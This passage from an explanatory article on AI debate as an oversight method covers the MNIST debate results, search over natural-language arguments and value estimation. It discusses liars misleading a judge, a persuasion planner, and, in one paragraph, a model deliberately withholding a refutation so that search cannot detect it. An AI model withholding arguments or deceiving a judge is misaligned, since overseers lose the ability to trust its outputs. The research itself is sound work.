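In the real experiment, averaging raised the honest player's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four. The table includes this correction. Averaging took 27 games per image for each order of play, or about 1.6 million rollouts in the six-pixel version. That was practical with a small image classifier as the judge, but it would take a great deal of compute with a large language model.

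### The lies that won

With six pixels, the liar still won 11.1% of the time, mostly by claiming the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no such clear pattern.

Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules were responsible. The best way to show that a digit is not an 8 may be to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the players could reveal only nonzero pixels. If this explanation is right, more rollouts would not have let the honest player win those games, because the rules did not allow the refutation it needed.

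### A stronger comparison than random pixels

A single set of random pixels is a weak baseline. The search tested thousands of different sets on every image, so some of its advantage could have come from querying the judge so many times rather than from having an opponent. Irving and colleagues did not test this.

A later experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, divided each image into 36 cells, of which the players revealed four. There are only 58,905 possible sets of four cells, few enough for a computer to work out the best play exactly, with no search noise. The judge again trained on random selections and then stayed fixed. It recognised 60.6% of MNIST digits from one random set of cells.

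In this version the first debater could claim any digit, and it claimed the one it could best defend against a critic. The claim was correct about 95% of the time. A single agent with no opponent, which picked the digit and cells that the judge found most convincing, was right 90.4% of the time, so having an opponent helped with this judge. But averaging the judge's predictions over all the possible sets, with no debaters, gave 93.5%, less than two points below debate.

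Averaging may do so well because almost any part of a digit gives some evidence of which digit it is. The post makes this point and contrasts it with picking random lines from a book, which would seldom help to answer a specific question. Debate could have a larger advantage over averaging on such questions, but the image experiments cannot confirm this.

The results also depend on the fixed judge, which was trained on random cells rather than cells that players had selected to mislead it. When the researchers trained judges on the cells that players chose and included the claimed digit in the input, the claims were correct about 94% of the time, both in the best debates and with a single unopposed agent. These runs searched a sample of 1,296 plays per image instead of the whole tree. In another set of runs, where the judge's input did not include the claim, accuracy improved when the input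 showed which player had revealed each cell, information the 2018 judge did not have. In one four-turn version, the judge's accuracy was 85.2% with this information and 73.7% without it.

### From pixels to arguments

The 2018 debaters searched each test image from scratch, without any learning, and could consult the judge as often as the search required. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limit of debaters that generalise perfectly, although the judge still had to generalise to new images. A trained debater would have to choose good pixels on an unfamiliar digit without first trying them out on the judge. The experiment tested the search half of expert iteration but not distillation, so a network trained to imitate the search might have had lower win rates.

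The search also began with a complete list of moves, all equally likely. It was therefore not biased against pixels that could expose the lie, whereas Bob's policy is biased against mentioning the road closure in the speed-camera debate. The experiment could show that search finds good moves among 150 equally likely ones, but not that it recovers a refutation that a trained policy has almost stopped producing.

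Unlike a liar in a language debate, the liar in the MNIST game also could not make up evidence. It could mislead the judge only by choosing which true pixels to show. Irving and colleagues' intuition was that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. After describing the MNIST result, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called for more evidence on whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check, and on whether people can judge debaters who are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

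Irving and colleagues took a step in this direction with a game for people. Two debaters look at a photo of a cat or a dog hidden from the judge. They may say anything about it, true or false, but each can reveal one real pixel. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might claim it is a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. The honest player keeps pressing until they disagree about a particular pixel, then reveals it. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won.

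The footnote in the speed-camera debate could settle the argument in the same way, if the judge can look it up. Bob's complaint that the sample is too small is harder to settle, because the debaters may agree on every number in the report and still disagree about what they prove.

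## Choosing which arguments to search: the branching factor of language

The *branching factor* of a game is the number of different moves available at a turn. The MNIST players could list every legal move before they began to search, but a natural-language debate has such a large branching factor that a search can examine only a tiny sample of the moves. The results of the search therefore depend on how it picks that sample.

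### A wide tree is easy to judge and hard to search

In an online discussion of his and his colleagues' proposal, Irving wrote that debate can handle trees with a high branching factor, which allows debates to stay short where amplification needs deeper trees. For example, if the vacation question has 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can compare any two, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the debate ends after two moves. Under amplification, a person might split the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half, and keep splitting about ten times to reach single destinations. Adding more destinations doesn't make the debate longer, because Bob still needs only one counterexample.

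In the same discussion, Christiano made the related point that an error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a strategic debater could steer the debate towards it.

Both arguments are about the game and leave open how a debater learns to play it. Bob still has to find the one reply in $N$ that is a refutation, and if he has no idea where to look, he will try about $N/2$ replies on average. Christiano's debater likewise has to know, or guess well, where the error is before it can steer towards it.

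In language, $N$ is enormous. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves and a Go position at most 362 options. A speech of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of 50,000, allows

$$50{,}000^{100}\approx 10^{470}$$

different strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only three tokens made sense at each position, there would be $3^{100}\approx 5\times10^{47}$ speeches left.

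Most of those speeches repeat one another in different words. There may be only a few dozen distinct arguments about whether the speed cameras worked, about as many as there are legal moves in a typical chess position. But nobody has a list of these arguments, and a program can't easily tell when two speeches make the same one.

### What counts as one move

The size of the tree depends on what the search treats as a single move. In *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, Li (2025) found that systems that write code often search over single tokens, reasoning systems over "thoughts" of one or more tokens, and dialogue planners over intents, such as making an emotional appeal. For a debate of eight speeches, each with five sentences totaling 100 tokens, the choice affects the tree's size as follows.

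| Unit | Options at each step | Steps in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 50,000 | 800 |
| Sentence | about $10^{94}$ | 40 |
| Whole speech | about $10^{470}$ | 8 |
| Type of argument | perhaps 10 | 8 |

In a search over tokens, every option is available, because a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. But the tree is 800 levels deep, and most tokens have no merit of their own that a search could measure. DeepSeek gave the size of the token tree as one reason MCTS failed in its work on the R1 reasoning model. Christiano also suggested that when a large action is broken into small ones, working out the next piece of an answer from the pieces so far may be harder than producing the whole answer.

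Treating each sentence as a move is a compromise between searching over tokens and searching over whole speeches. AlphaProof similarly treats a line of code as a move. The search can drop a speech after a bad first sentence or try several endings for one that starts well. But it has to estimate the value of an unfinished speech, and a sentence that concedes a point may look like a mistake until the next sentence explains why the point doesn't matter.

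Whole speeches fit the rules of debate best, since the opponent replies to a complete speech. However, each candidate speech takes a lot of compute to generate, and the search can't value its parts separately. If Bob mentions the road closure and then adds a silly claim about the weather, the search gives the two claims a single value.

Searching over types of argument, such as "question the data" or "suggest another cause", makes the tree small enough to list in full. Ten types over eight turns give 100 million sequences, fewer than the 490 million in the four-pixel MNIST game. Random noise at the root can then reach every option, as in Go. But the search then chooses only the type of argument, not its content. For example, "suggest another cause" covers both the roadworks and the weather, but only the roadworks refute Alice.

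### Sampling candidates from the policy

The simplest method, and the one in the training loop described earlier, is to let the policy write $k$ speeches and search among those. If a refutation has probability $p$ in each sample, it appears at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p=0.001$ and 32 candidates, this probability is 3.15%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 candidates, or about $3/p$ for any small $p$.

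Searching thousands of candidates might be feasible at a single turn, but the search also has to choose candidates for the replies. Eight candidates at each of four turns make $8^4=4{,}096$ complete debates, and writing them takes $8+64+512+4{,}096=4{,}680$ speeches. With 32 candidates per turn, there are about 1.05 million debates and 1.08 million speeches.

MCTS avoids most of this by expanding only the lines that look promising, but it still takes a lot of compute. With 800 simulations per turn and eight new candidates for each position it adds, the search generates 6,400 speeches to choose one. Over an eight-turn debate, that comes to 51,200 speeches, compared with eight in ordinary self-play.

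The speed-camera refutation shows how much this extra work could help. Bob mentions the closure in 1 of 100 replies and then cites the footnote in 1 of 100, so self-play would need about 30,000 debates for a 95% chance of seeing both together. A search has about the same chance if it samples 370 candidates at each of Bob's two turns. That takes 740 speeches by Bob if the search samples follow-ups only after the closure, but about 137,000 if it samples 370 follow-ups to each of his first replies. Most of the advantage therefore depends on recognising that the closure is worth pursuing before anyone has cited the footnote.

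Ahmad, Lelis and Bowling (2020) explain in *Marginal Utility for Planning in Continuous or Large Discrete Action Spaces* why a better policy doesn't always supply better candidates. Training a policy to match a search rewards it for moves that are good on average, while the search needs only one of its candidates to be very good. Four replies that each win 30% of the time have a higher average than one that wins 90% and three that never win, but the second set is more useful to Bob.

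Their remedy is to train a separate generator that produces candidates $a_1,\dots,a_m$ for a position $s$ and earns

$$Q(s,a_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\max\!\Big(0,\;Q(s,a_i)-\max_{j<i}Q(s,a_j)\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of a move. Each candidate after the first gets credit only for improving on the best one before it. If Bob's replies have winning chances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, the credits are 0.05, 0, 0.25 and 0. They add up to 0.30, the value of the best reply. Rewarding that maximum directly would give a training signal to the best candidate alone, whereas this version rewards every candidate that was an improvement when it came up. The training step also holds the earlier values fixed, so that the generator can't gain by making its first candidates worse.

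Ahmad and colleagues tested the generator on the last shot in a round of curling and on a game of choosing locations on a grid, with a million possible actions. Searches that used its candidates did better than those that sampled from a trained policy or used hand-written rules. Both tests involved a single decision with no reply to anticipate, and the program could measure the result accurately. In debate, the generator would instead have to learn from a judge's verdicts. The idea still carries over, because the generator would get no reward for proposing a fifth version of the small-sample complaint.

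### Adding candidates slowly and merging paraphrases

A standard search can get stuck at the first level of the tree when every new sample is a new action. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), a paper on planning with incomplete information, points out that the usual selection rule always picks an untried action if there is one. With an unlimited supply of actions, the search never tries the same one twice and gathers no information about what happens next.

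*Progressive widening* prevents this by adding candidates only as visits to the position accumulate. It caps their number at $C\,N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits and $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions such as an angle or a speed, credits the idea to Coulom. In his original 2007 version, the number of candidates grew with the logarithm of the visits.

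For debate, the rule would concentrate the search on positions that matter, but it is slow to reach rare arguments. With $C=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a position with 800 visits has 28 candidates. There is a 2.8% chance that they include the one-in-1,000 refutation, and reaching 3,000 candidates would take 9 million visits. The rule works best when the first few candidates are already good.

Another way to save effort is to let similar candidates share their results. If 20 of Bob's 32 speeches complain about the sample size, the search shouldn't have to discover 20 times that the complaint is weak. *Parallelization of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Domains* (2020) does this for actions that lie close together: after a simulation of one action, it also updates the others, weighted by their similarity. Ahmad and colleagues use the same principle to estimate the value of an action $a$ from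 all the simulations so far:

$$\hat Q(a)=\frac{\sum_i K(a,a_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(a,a_i)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the action in simulation $i$, $r_i$ is its result, and $K$ measures similarity. Suppose one speech has won one of two simulations, and another, with similarity 0.8 to the first, has won two of ten. The estimate for the first speech is then $(1+0.8\times2)/(2+0.8\times10)=0.26$ instead of 0.5.

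If the two speeches really are paraphrases, 0.26 is the better estimate, because it rests on more evidence. But if the first mentions the footnote and the second leaves it out, they would still share most of their words, and the failures of the incomplete refutation would lower the estimate for the complete one. Curling doesn't have this problem, because the similarity between two shots is the probability that a player who intends one will accidentally deliver the other. There is no comparable measure of how often two similar speeches would get the same verdict.

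### Searching over types of argument

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) runs MCTS over *dialogue acts*, which are types of utterance. Its system, GDP-Zero, tries to persuade a user to donate to Save the Children and involves no training. The April 2023 version of ChatGPT proposes the acts, writes the system's lines, plays the user and estimates the chance of success.

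Each node of the tree is a sequence of acts without fixed wording. Apart from the usual updating of visit counts and averages, a simulation works like this:

1. Starting from the current conversation, follow the acts that score highest under a version of the PUCT rule. At each step, write a new utterance and a new user reply for the chosen act, or reuse one from a small store once the store is full.
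2. At a new node, ask ChatGPT several times which act should come next, and turn its answers into probabilities.
3. Estimate the value by adding a direct request for a donation to the conversation and sampling the user's reaction several times.

When the search ends, the system picks the most-visited act and, from the utterances stored for it, the one that led to the best results. Yu and colleagues rewrite utterances during the search because one unusual reply, if fixed in the tree, would distort everything below it. Removing this rewriting reduced persuasiveness more than removing any other component they tested.

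ChatGPT also served as the judge. Over 154 turns from 20 conversations, it compared replies produced with planning to replies that ChatGPT wrote without planning.

| Simulations | Planned reply preferred | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18 s |
| 10 | 50.9% | 36 s |
| 20 | 53.2% | 75 s |
| 50 | 59.3% | 740 s |

Five or ten simulations made almost no difference, and 50 made a modest difference. Changing the value the search assumes for untried acts raised the result at ten simulations to 57.8% without taking more time, so some of the benefit depends on settings rather than search depth.

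Yu and colleagues then had crowdworkers talk to the systems and collected 40 ratings of GDP-Zero and 35 of plain ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the crowdworkers rated GDP-Zero more convincing (4.38 against 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). Their stated probability of donating was 0.79 with GDP-Zero and 0.73 with ChatGPT, but Yu and colleagues do not mark this difference as statistically significant.

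This is useful evidence that lookahead can improve natural-language arguments, even with a model that is weak by current standards. But the user in these conversations isn't an opponent looking for the most damaging reply. The list of acts was also short, and Yu and colleagues expected the method to be very inefficient with finer categories, because these would multiply into a massive number of combinations.

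Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, dropped the tree and kept the acts. Their planner gives each act a weight $w(a)$ and chooses acts with probability $P(a)$ proportional to $e^{w(a)}$. It plays a conversation to the end, scores it, and remembers the best sequence of acts so far. For each act $a$ in that sequence, it then changes the weights:

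$$w(a)\leftarrow w(a)+\alpha\,(1-P(a)),\qquad w(a')\leftarrow w(a')-\alpha\,P(a')\ \text{ for every other act } a'.$$

With five equally likely acts and $\alpha=1$, a single update raises the chosen act's probability from 20% to about 40%. A level-1 search repeats this up to ten times. A level-2 search runs up to ten level-1 searches and learns from the best sequence each one finds, which is why the method is called *nested rollout policy adaptation*.

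On the same charity task, with a newer model writing the conversations, ChatGPT preferred the level-1 replies to its own unplanned ones 68.6% of the time, after 239 seconds of planning. It preferred the level-2 replies 77.5% of the time, after 1,039 seconds, and GDP-Zero's replies 58.7% of the time, after 636 seconds. Wang and colleagues also reported success rates of 100% in simulated emotional support, tutoring and price negotiation, where the planner chose among 5 to 11 acts. Language models played the users and did the scoring, so these results may partly reflect simulated users who were easy to satisfy. The researchers noticed bias in the automatic judging and added human raters, but the raters compared level 1 only with level 2.

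A more basic problem with using the method to search debates is that it learns from the best conversation it has seen, and Bob's best debate may be one in which Alice argued badly. A debate version would need Alice to improve against each of Bob's plans before Bob learned from that plan. It would also need weights that depend on the transcript, because a single weight per act cannot represent the rule that Bob should cite a source after Alice denies the closure and do something else otherwise.

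### Planning in an embedding space

Generating text takes up most of the time in these searches. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) simulates future turns without writing them out. A language model proposes a few replies as text, and another model turns the conversation and each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MCTS then runs on vectors. One small network predicts where the conversation will move next, and another predicts the reward at each point.

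SCOPE simulated each conversation about 92 times faster than it could be simulated in text. Across 100 opening prompts and five turns of conversation, SCOPE collected more reward with one second of planning than ordinary MCTS did with 70 seconds. Looking further ahead helped up to about four turns and made little difference after that.

The two rewards in these tests were the length of the user's replies and the harmlessness of the conversation, with a language model playing the user. A vector can plausibly capture broad properties like these, but whether a rebuttal succeeds can depend on a single detail, such as whether the report's figures are raw counts. A point in the vector space might also lie near many good rebuttals without corresponding to any argument that the report supports. A debate search could use the vectors to select candidates and then write out those debates in full, but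 it would still choose from the replies that the language model proposed at the start.

### Search without a tree

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, start from the fact that MCTS learns about a position only by returning to it. Visit counts are of little use if almost every simulation leads somewhere new. Their method makes a temporary copy of the policy and trains it during the search. A simulation samples moves $a_i$ at positions $s_i$ from this copy until it stops at a position $s_L$, and a value network then supplies $V(s_L)$, between $-1$ and $1$. The copy's parameters $\theta$ change by

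$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,V(s_L)\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i),$$

which makes the moves more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. Only the first move still uses the PUCT rule. To keep the search fast, the researchers update just the last part of the network.

In Hex, with 800 simulations per move, the method was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than a search whose policy stayed fixed below the first move, and about 20 points weaker than MCTS. When used in expert iteration, it trained a program that beat MoHex 2.0, a later version of the program in the earlier Hex experiments, 375 games to 273 on an 81-cell board, although MoHex used 10,000 simulations. A program trained with the fixed-policy search lost to MoHex 540 games to 108. Training with MCTS produced the strongest networks.

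This approach suits language because a neural network generalises. If the roadworks argument wins one simulated debate, the update also makes other wordings of it more likely, even in branches the search has not visited. Nobody has to define when two speeches are paraphrases. But Anthony and colleagues tested it only on Hex, on boards of at most 169 cells. Their simulations stopped as soon as the sequence of moves was new, which in debate would end nearly every simulation after one speech. They noted that very large action spaces would need another rule.

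The update also has the weakness of ordinary self-play, on a smaller scale. Bob keeps losing when he mentions the closure without the footnote, and each loss makes him less likely to mention the closure in the next simulation.

### Large games with an oracle

Theoretical work shows that a game with a huge number of moves isn't necessarily hard to learn, if the learner has enough help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, study players who meet repeatedly in a game with $N=2^n$ moves, where $n$ is the length of a response. They measure a player's *external regret*, which is the reward it would have earned by playing the single best fixed move in every round, minus the reward it did earn. In a zero-sum game such as debate, if both players keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

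Checking all $N$ moves is infeasible, so the theory assumes the player has an *oracle*, a procedure that instantly returns the best response to the opponent's past play. Earlier work had proved that even with such an oracle, efficient algorithms can still suffer regret of order $\sqrt N$, which for 100-token speeches is about $10^{235}$. Part of the difficulty is that a player who always gives the best response to the past is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knew this rule could predict every move and beat it.

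The solution is to add random noise to the reward of every move before the oracle picks the best one. With this *smooth* oracle, a known algorithm keeps the expected regret after $T$ rounds to order

$$\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

For $N=10^{470}$, $\ln N$ is only about 1,082. If we ignore constant factors, the average regret per round would fall to 0.1 after roughly 108,000 debates. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also controls a second kind of regret, which matters in games that are not zero-sum.

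The logarithm makes the branching factor seem manageable only because the bound assumes an oracle that can find the best of $10^{470}$ speeches in one step. A language model that samples 32 speeches and returns the best is a much weaker oracle, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

The accompanying debate experiment tested the value of noise in a loose sense. GPT-3.5 served as both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of the QuALITY dataset. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. Only the debaters could read the passage. In the control condition, the debaters always wrote their most probable text. The variants added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters sample their text at random, or did both.

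The judge chose the correct answer more often with both kinds of noise than in the control condition ($p=0.045$ on a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared three variants with the control and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. The debaters also did no training or search. At most, the experiment suggests that a debater misses better arguments when it always gives its most probable speech.

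### Getting a rare argument onto the list

A debate search could use types of argument only to propose candidate speeches, then compare the speeches themselves. Suppose 5% of Bob's replies suggest another cause for the fall in accidents, and one in five of those mentions the roadworks, which gives the 1% from the speed-camera example. Thirty-two ordinary samples include the roadworks 27% of the time. If the search instead asks for four speeches of each of eight types, it still draws 32, but the chance that at least one of the four about other causes mentions the roadworks is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. Because the search compares speeches rather than types, the roadworks and the weather no longer share a value.

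This helps when the policy knows the argument but seldom uses it. If the model has not connected the closure with the accident figures, then $p$ is zero and no number of samples will help. A model that deliberately withheld the argument would produce the same result. The search can rank only the replies it is given, so it would pick the best of Bob's vague complaints, and its visit counts would look the same as if Alice's claim had no refutation.

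## Valuing an unfinished debate without a value function

A search has to rank the replies it samples, usually long before the debates they belong to have ended. AlphaGo Zero's value network does this for positions in Go, while the MNIST games were short enough for every simulation to run to the end. In a language debate with eight turns and 800 simulations per turn, finishing every simulated debate could take up to

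$$800\times(7+6+5+4+3+2+1+0)=22{,}400$$

speeches, on top of the ones the search writes as candidates, and a verdict for every simulation. A value function would replace all of this with quick estimates.

### Being ahead and going on to win

In chess, even a beginner can make a rough estimate of who is winning by counting pieces, because a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. Debate has no equivalent count, since one argument may be worth more than five others and a single sentence can change who is ahead. In the speed-camera debate, Bob looks beaten after Alice replies that the figures already allow for the road closure, but he then wins because of the footnote.

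It helps to separate two quantities. Let $h$ be the transcript so far, $H$ the finished transcript, and $J(h)$ the probability that the judge would side with Bob if the debate stopped at $h$. The search needs

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,J(H)\mid h\,],$$

the average verdict over the ways the debate might continue. $J$ and $V$ agree at the end. Before that, they are sure to agree only if the judge already allows for everything the debaters are likely to say next, and a judge who could do that would hardly need the debate. In the vacation example, the judge's opinion swings from Bali to Alaska and back, although Bali wins under best play all along.

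### Rollouts, and the players who finish them

Rollouts estimate $V(h)$ directly. Alice's and Bob's policies write the remaining speeches, the judge decides, and the search averages the verdicts of $n$ such continuations. This needs no training, and every estimate rests on complete debates, but it requires generating many speeches. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is Bob's true chance of winning, so near $p=0.5$ it takes 100 rollouts to bring the error down to five percentage points. If four speeches remain, valuing one position takes 400 generated speeches.

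A more serious problem is that the result depends on who plays the rollouts. If $\alpha$ is Alice's policy and $\beta$ is Bob's, the average converges to $V^{\alpha,\beta}(h)$, the value for those two players, which may be far from the value under best play. Suppose Bob has just mentioned the road closure. He wins if Alice fails to deny that it matters, or if he answers her denial with the footnote, and otherwise he loses. His chance of winning is then:

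| | Alice always denies it | Alice denies it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob cites the footnote 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Bob always cites the footnote | 1 | 1 |

The speech is the same in all four cases. When Bob rarely follows up and Alice is competent, the closure scores lower in rollouts than his vague complaints, which win one debate in 20. When Alice is careless, it scores far higher than those complaints, even if Bob doesn't know how to defend it.

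Rollouts can overvalue a false claim when the opponent is careless. Suppose Bob finds the full refutation with probability $q$, and Alice wins none of the debates in which he finds it and 95% of the rest. Rollouts then value her claim at $0.95(1-q)$. At the earlier rate of one in 10,000, this is 0.9499, while the value under best play is 0. More rollouts would only estimate this wrong value more precisely. Self-play makes the error likely because Alice and Bob share weights.

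The tree corrects some of this, because wherever the search has visited Bob's options often enough, it uses the best reply it has found. Rollouts matter only at the tree's edge. A trainer could also use several versions of Bob, such as one with more time to think and one told to check every figure against the source. Suppose one of five versions finds the refutation half the time and the others never do. Alice's average win rate is still 0.855, but her lowest is 0.475, so the lowest rate gives a better warning of the refutation. It is also more affected by luck, as is the best of nine lies in the MNIST game.

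### Value networks trained on past verdicts

A value network moves most of the computation into training. Once trained on finished debates, as in the training loop described earlier, it can value a new position in a single pass.

*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of learning to value unfinished answers in single-player tasks. The researchers sampled answers to training questions from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and checked them. They then trained a second model of the same kind to predict the outcome from the question and the steps so far, using a squared-error loss like AlphaGo Zero's.

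The alternative at the time was to ask a language model how promising a partial answer looked. Feng and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and Game24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. The same fine-tuned model wrote the steps in every case, and a simple search kept the steps with the best values.

| Source of the values | GSM8K | Game24 |
|---|---|---|
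| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on outcomes | 52.5% | 64.8% |

GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model in general, so training on outcomes made up for a large difference in ability. Models have improved so much since then that the size of the gap is now mostly of historical interest.

Learned values mattered most in deep trees. In Game24, which is at most four steps deep, a search that scored only finished answers solved 69.3% of problems. An AlphaZero-style search that stopped partway and used the network's value estimate solved 63.3%, but generated about a third fewer tokens. In a text-generation task 64 tokens deep, the AlphaZero-style search earned a reward of 2.22 with 186 passes through the model, while scoring only finished texts earned 0.16 with 592. An eight-speech debate is closer in depth to Game24 if the search treats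 each speech as a move, but the tree is about 40 levels deep if each sentence is a move.

Some of the gains from search disappeared when Feng and colleagues equalised the computation across methods. On GSM8K, sampling several answers and taking a vote weighted by a trained scorer reached 52.3% with 500 tokens per problem, about the same as the AlphaZero-style search, which reached 51.9% with 561. The search kept a clear lead on Game24.

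They also ran one round of the full loop on GSM8K, training both the policy and the value network on the search's output. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.9% without search, and from 51.9% to 56.5% with search. Training on correct answers found by plain sampling gave 47.5% without search, so examples from the search improved the policy very little more than sampled ones did. One round can't show whether the gains would have continued.

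A debate version would have the same problem as rollouts. A network trained on past verdicts learns $V^{\alpha,\beta}$ for the players in those debates, and if no Bob in the data ever cited the footnote, the network will rate Alice's claim as safe. Training on verdicts from debates in which both sides searched, as AlphaGo Zero did with its games, would help to the extent that the search finds better replies.

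The labels also go out of date. Feng and colleagues got better results from retraining the value network on old and new answers together than from continuing to train it on new ones alone (56.5% against 55.2%, with some overlap between runs). A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct as the model improves, but a verdict that Alice beat an earlier version of Bob may be wrong for the current one. Mixing in old debates could therefore teach the network to give high values to lies that no longer work.

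### DeepSeek's failed attempt and what came after

The best-known negative result comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an unsuccessful attempt to train a reasoning model with MCTS. DeepSeek's researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched over those steps with a pre-trained value model, and trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting answers. They then repeated the process.

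DeepSeek's early attempt to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) did not scale. To cope with the size of the tree, DeepSeek capped how far each node could expand, and the search got stuck in local optima. The search also relies on a value model to guide every step, but a model that can tell good steps from bad ones is hard to train, and without one the training loop did not keep improving the model. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can help when answering questions, but that improving a model repeatedly through its own search remained a significant challenge. DeepSeek gives no figures for the failure and warns against concluding from it that the method can't work.

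*DeepSeek-R1* lists related problems with process reward models, which score the individual steps of an answer. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and the policy can learn to exploit a learned scorer's errors. All three problems apply to debate, where a step that looks like a concession may set up the winning point.

Later work answers parts of this. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided defining a step by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2.5 million reasoning traces to give a value at every token. Using these values to guide search improved the performance of DeepSeek's models. This supports the first half of DeepSeek's conclusion, that values can help a finished model, and shows how much data they may need.

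*DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS inside the training loop. Ordinary training relies on a limited number of rollouts, which often miss critical lines of reasoning, and self-play in debate has a similar problem. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, with 5.7 times less GPU time than training for longer. So search during training can help when a program can check the answers.

The search may also have caused problems that were blamed on the value model. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, repeated Feng and colleagues' approach on GSM8K with larger budgets. Accuracy averaged 56.7% at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and fell to 53.6% at 16,000 to 18,000. In the failures, they found that the search had made most of its visits to a few options and then chosen the most visited one.

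The new version keeps the model and its value network but changes how the search picks moves. At the root, it uses *sequential halving*. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. Accuracy at the largest budget rose to 58.4%. In a separate test, going back to the PUCT rule at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the random noise that the method adds to the candidates' scores lowered it by 1.7.

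Sequential halving would give a rare rebuttal an early hearing. In the earlier example with two replies, PUCT first tried the road closure on simulation 164, whereas here each candidate that makes the starting list gets a simulation in the first round. The rule for dropping candidates also weighs value heavily against the prior. After one simulation each, and leaving out the noise, a reply with a prior of 0.01 survives against one with a prior of 0.99 if its value is higher by more than

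$$\frac{\ln 0.99-\ln 0.01}{50+1}\approx0.09.$$

If the value network rates the closure at 0.01 and the vague complaint at 0.05, the search drops the closure before looking for the footnote. A better selection rule can't correct for a value function that misjudges a move from the start.

A debater could also do without a separate value function. DeepSeek's successful model learned, from rewards for correct final answers, to check its reasoning, backtrack and try alternatives within one long chain of thought. *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model whose choices should approach those of AlphaZero-like search in the limit, without explicitly modelling values or rewards. A debater could similarly think through Alice's likely replies before it speaks. It would still have to judge, in its private reasoning, which line of argument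 is winning, and training would have to shape that judgment through verdicts alone.

None of these systems had an opponent. A partial solution to a mathematics problem has value if the same model can finish it correctly, but a partial case in a debate also has to hold up against an opponent's rebuttals.

### The judge's confidence partway through

The substitute that needs the least compute is to stop the imagined debate, show the judge the transcript, and use the judge's confidence as the value. This takes one call to the judge and no training. GDP-Zero, the dialogue planner described earlier, valued unfinished conversations in a similar way.

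This gives $J(h)$, but the search needs $V(h)$. Most speeches look strongest before anyone has answered them, as Bob's rebuttal about the drug trial's funding did. A search that always stops after Bob's turn would therefore favour claims that sound damaging but are easy to answer. Comparing positions only after both sides have had the same number of turns reduces this error, but it doesn't help Bob when his best argument takes two turns.

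The trainer could instead ask the judge to forecast the final verdict, or use past debates to work out how often a side goes on to win when the judge gives it 30% at turn four. Either method would correct for a judge who commits too early, but neither would distinguish between two positions that look equally weak for different reasons. After Alice's denial, the judge may give Bob 10% whether he had mentioned the road closure or the weather. Any formula that converts confidence into a forecast will give both positions the same value, even though in one of them Bob needs only one more sentence to win.

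### TreeDebater's scores for single arguments

A search can also score arguments one at a time and combine the scores. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with TreeDebater, a system for competitive debating, in which two sides argue over a motion before an audience. Each side has four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to close, so it has to choose which points to pursue. The winner is the side that more of the audience moves towards.

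TreeDebater plans before and during the debate without training the debater. It trains only two small scoring models, with 3 billion parameters each. One estimates how strongly an argument supports a claim, and the other estimates how strongly an argument attacks a claim. The training data came from Kialo, a website of argument trees where users rate each claim's impact on the claim above it as high, medium or none. The support model matched those ratings 67% of the time, and the attack model 72%.

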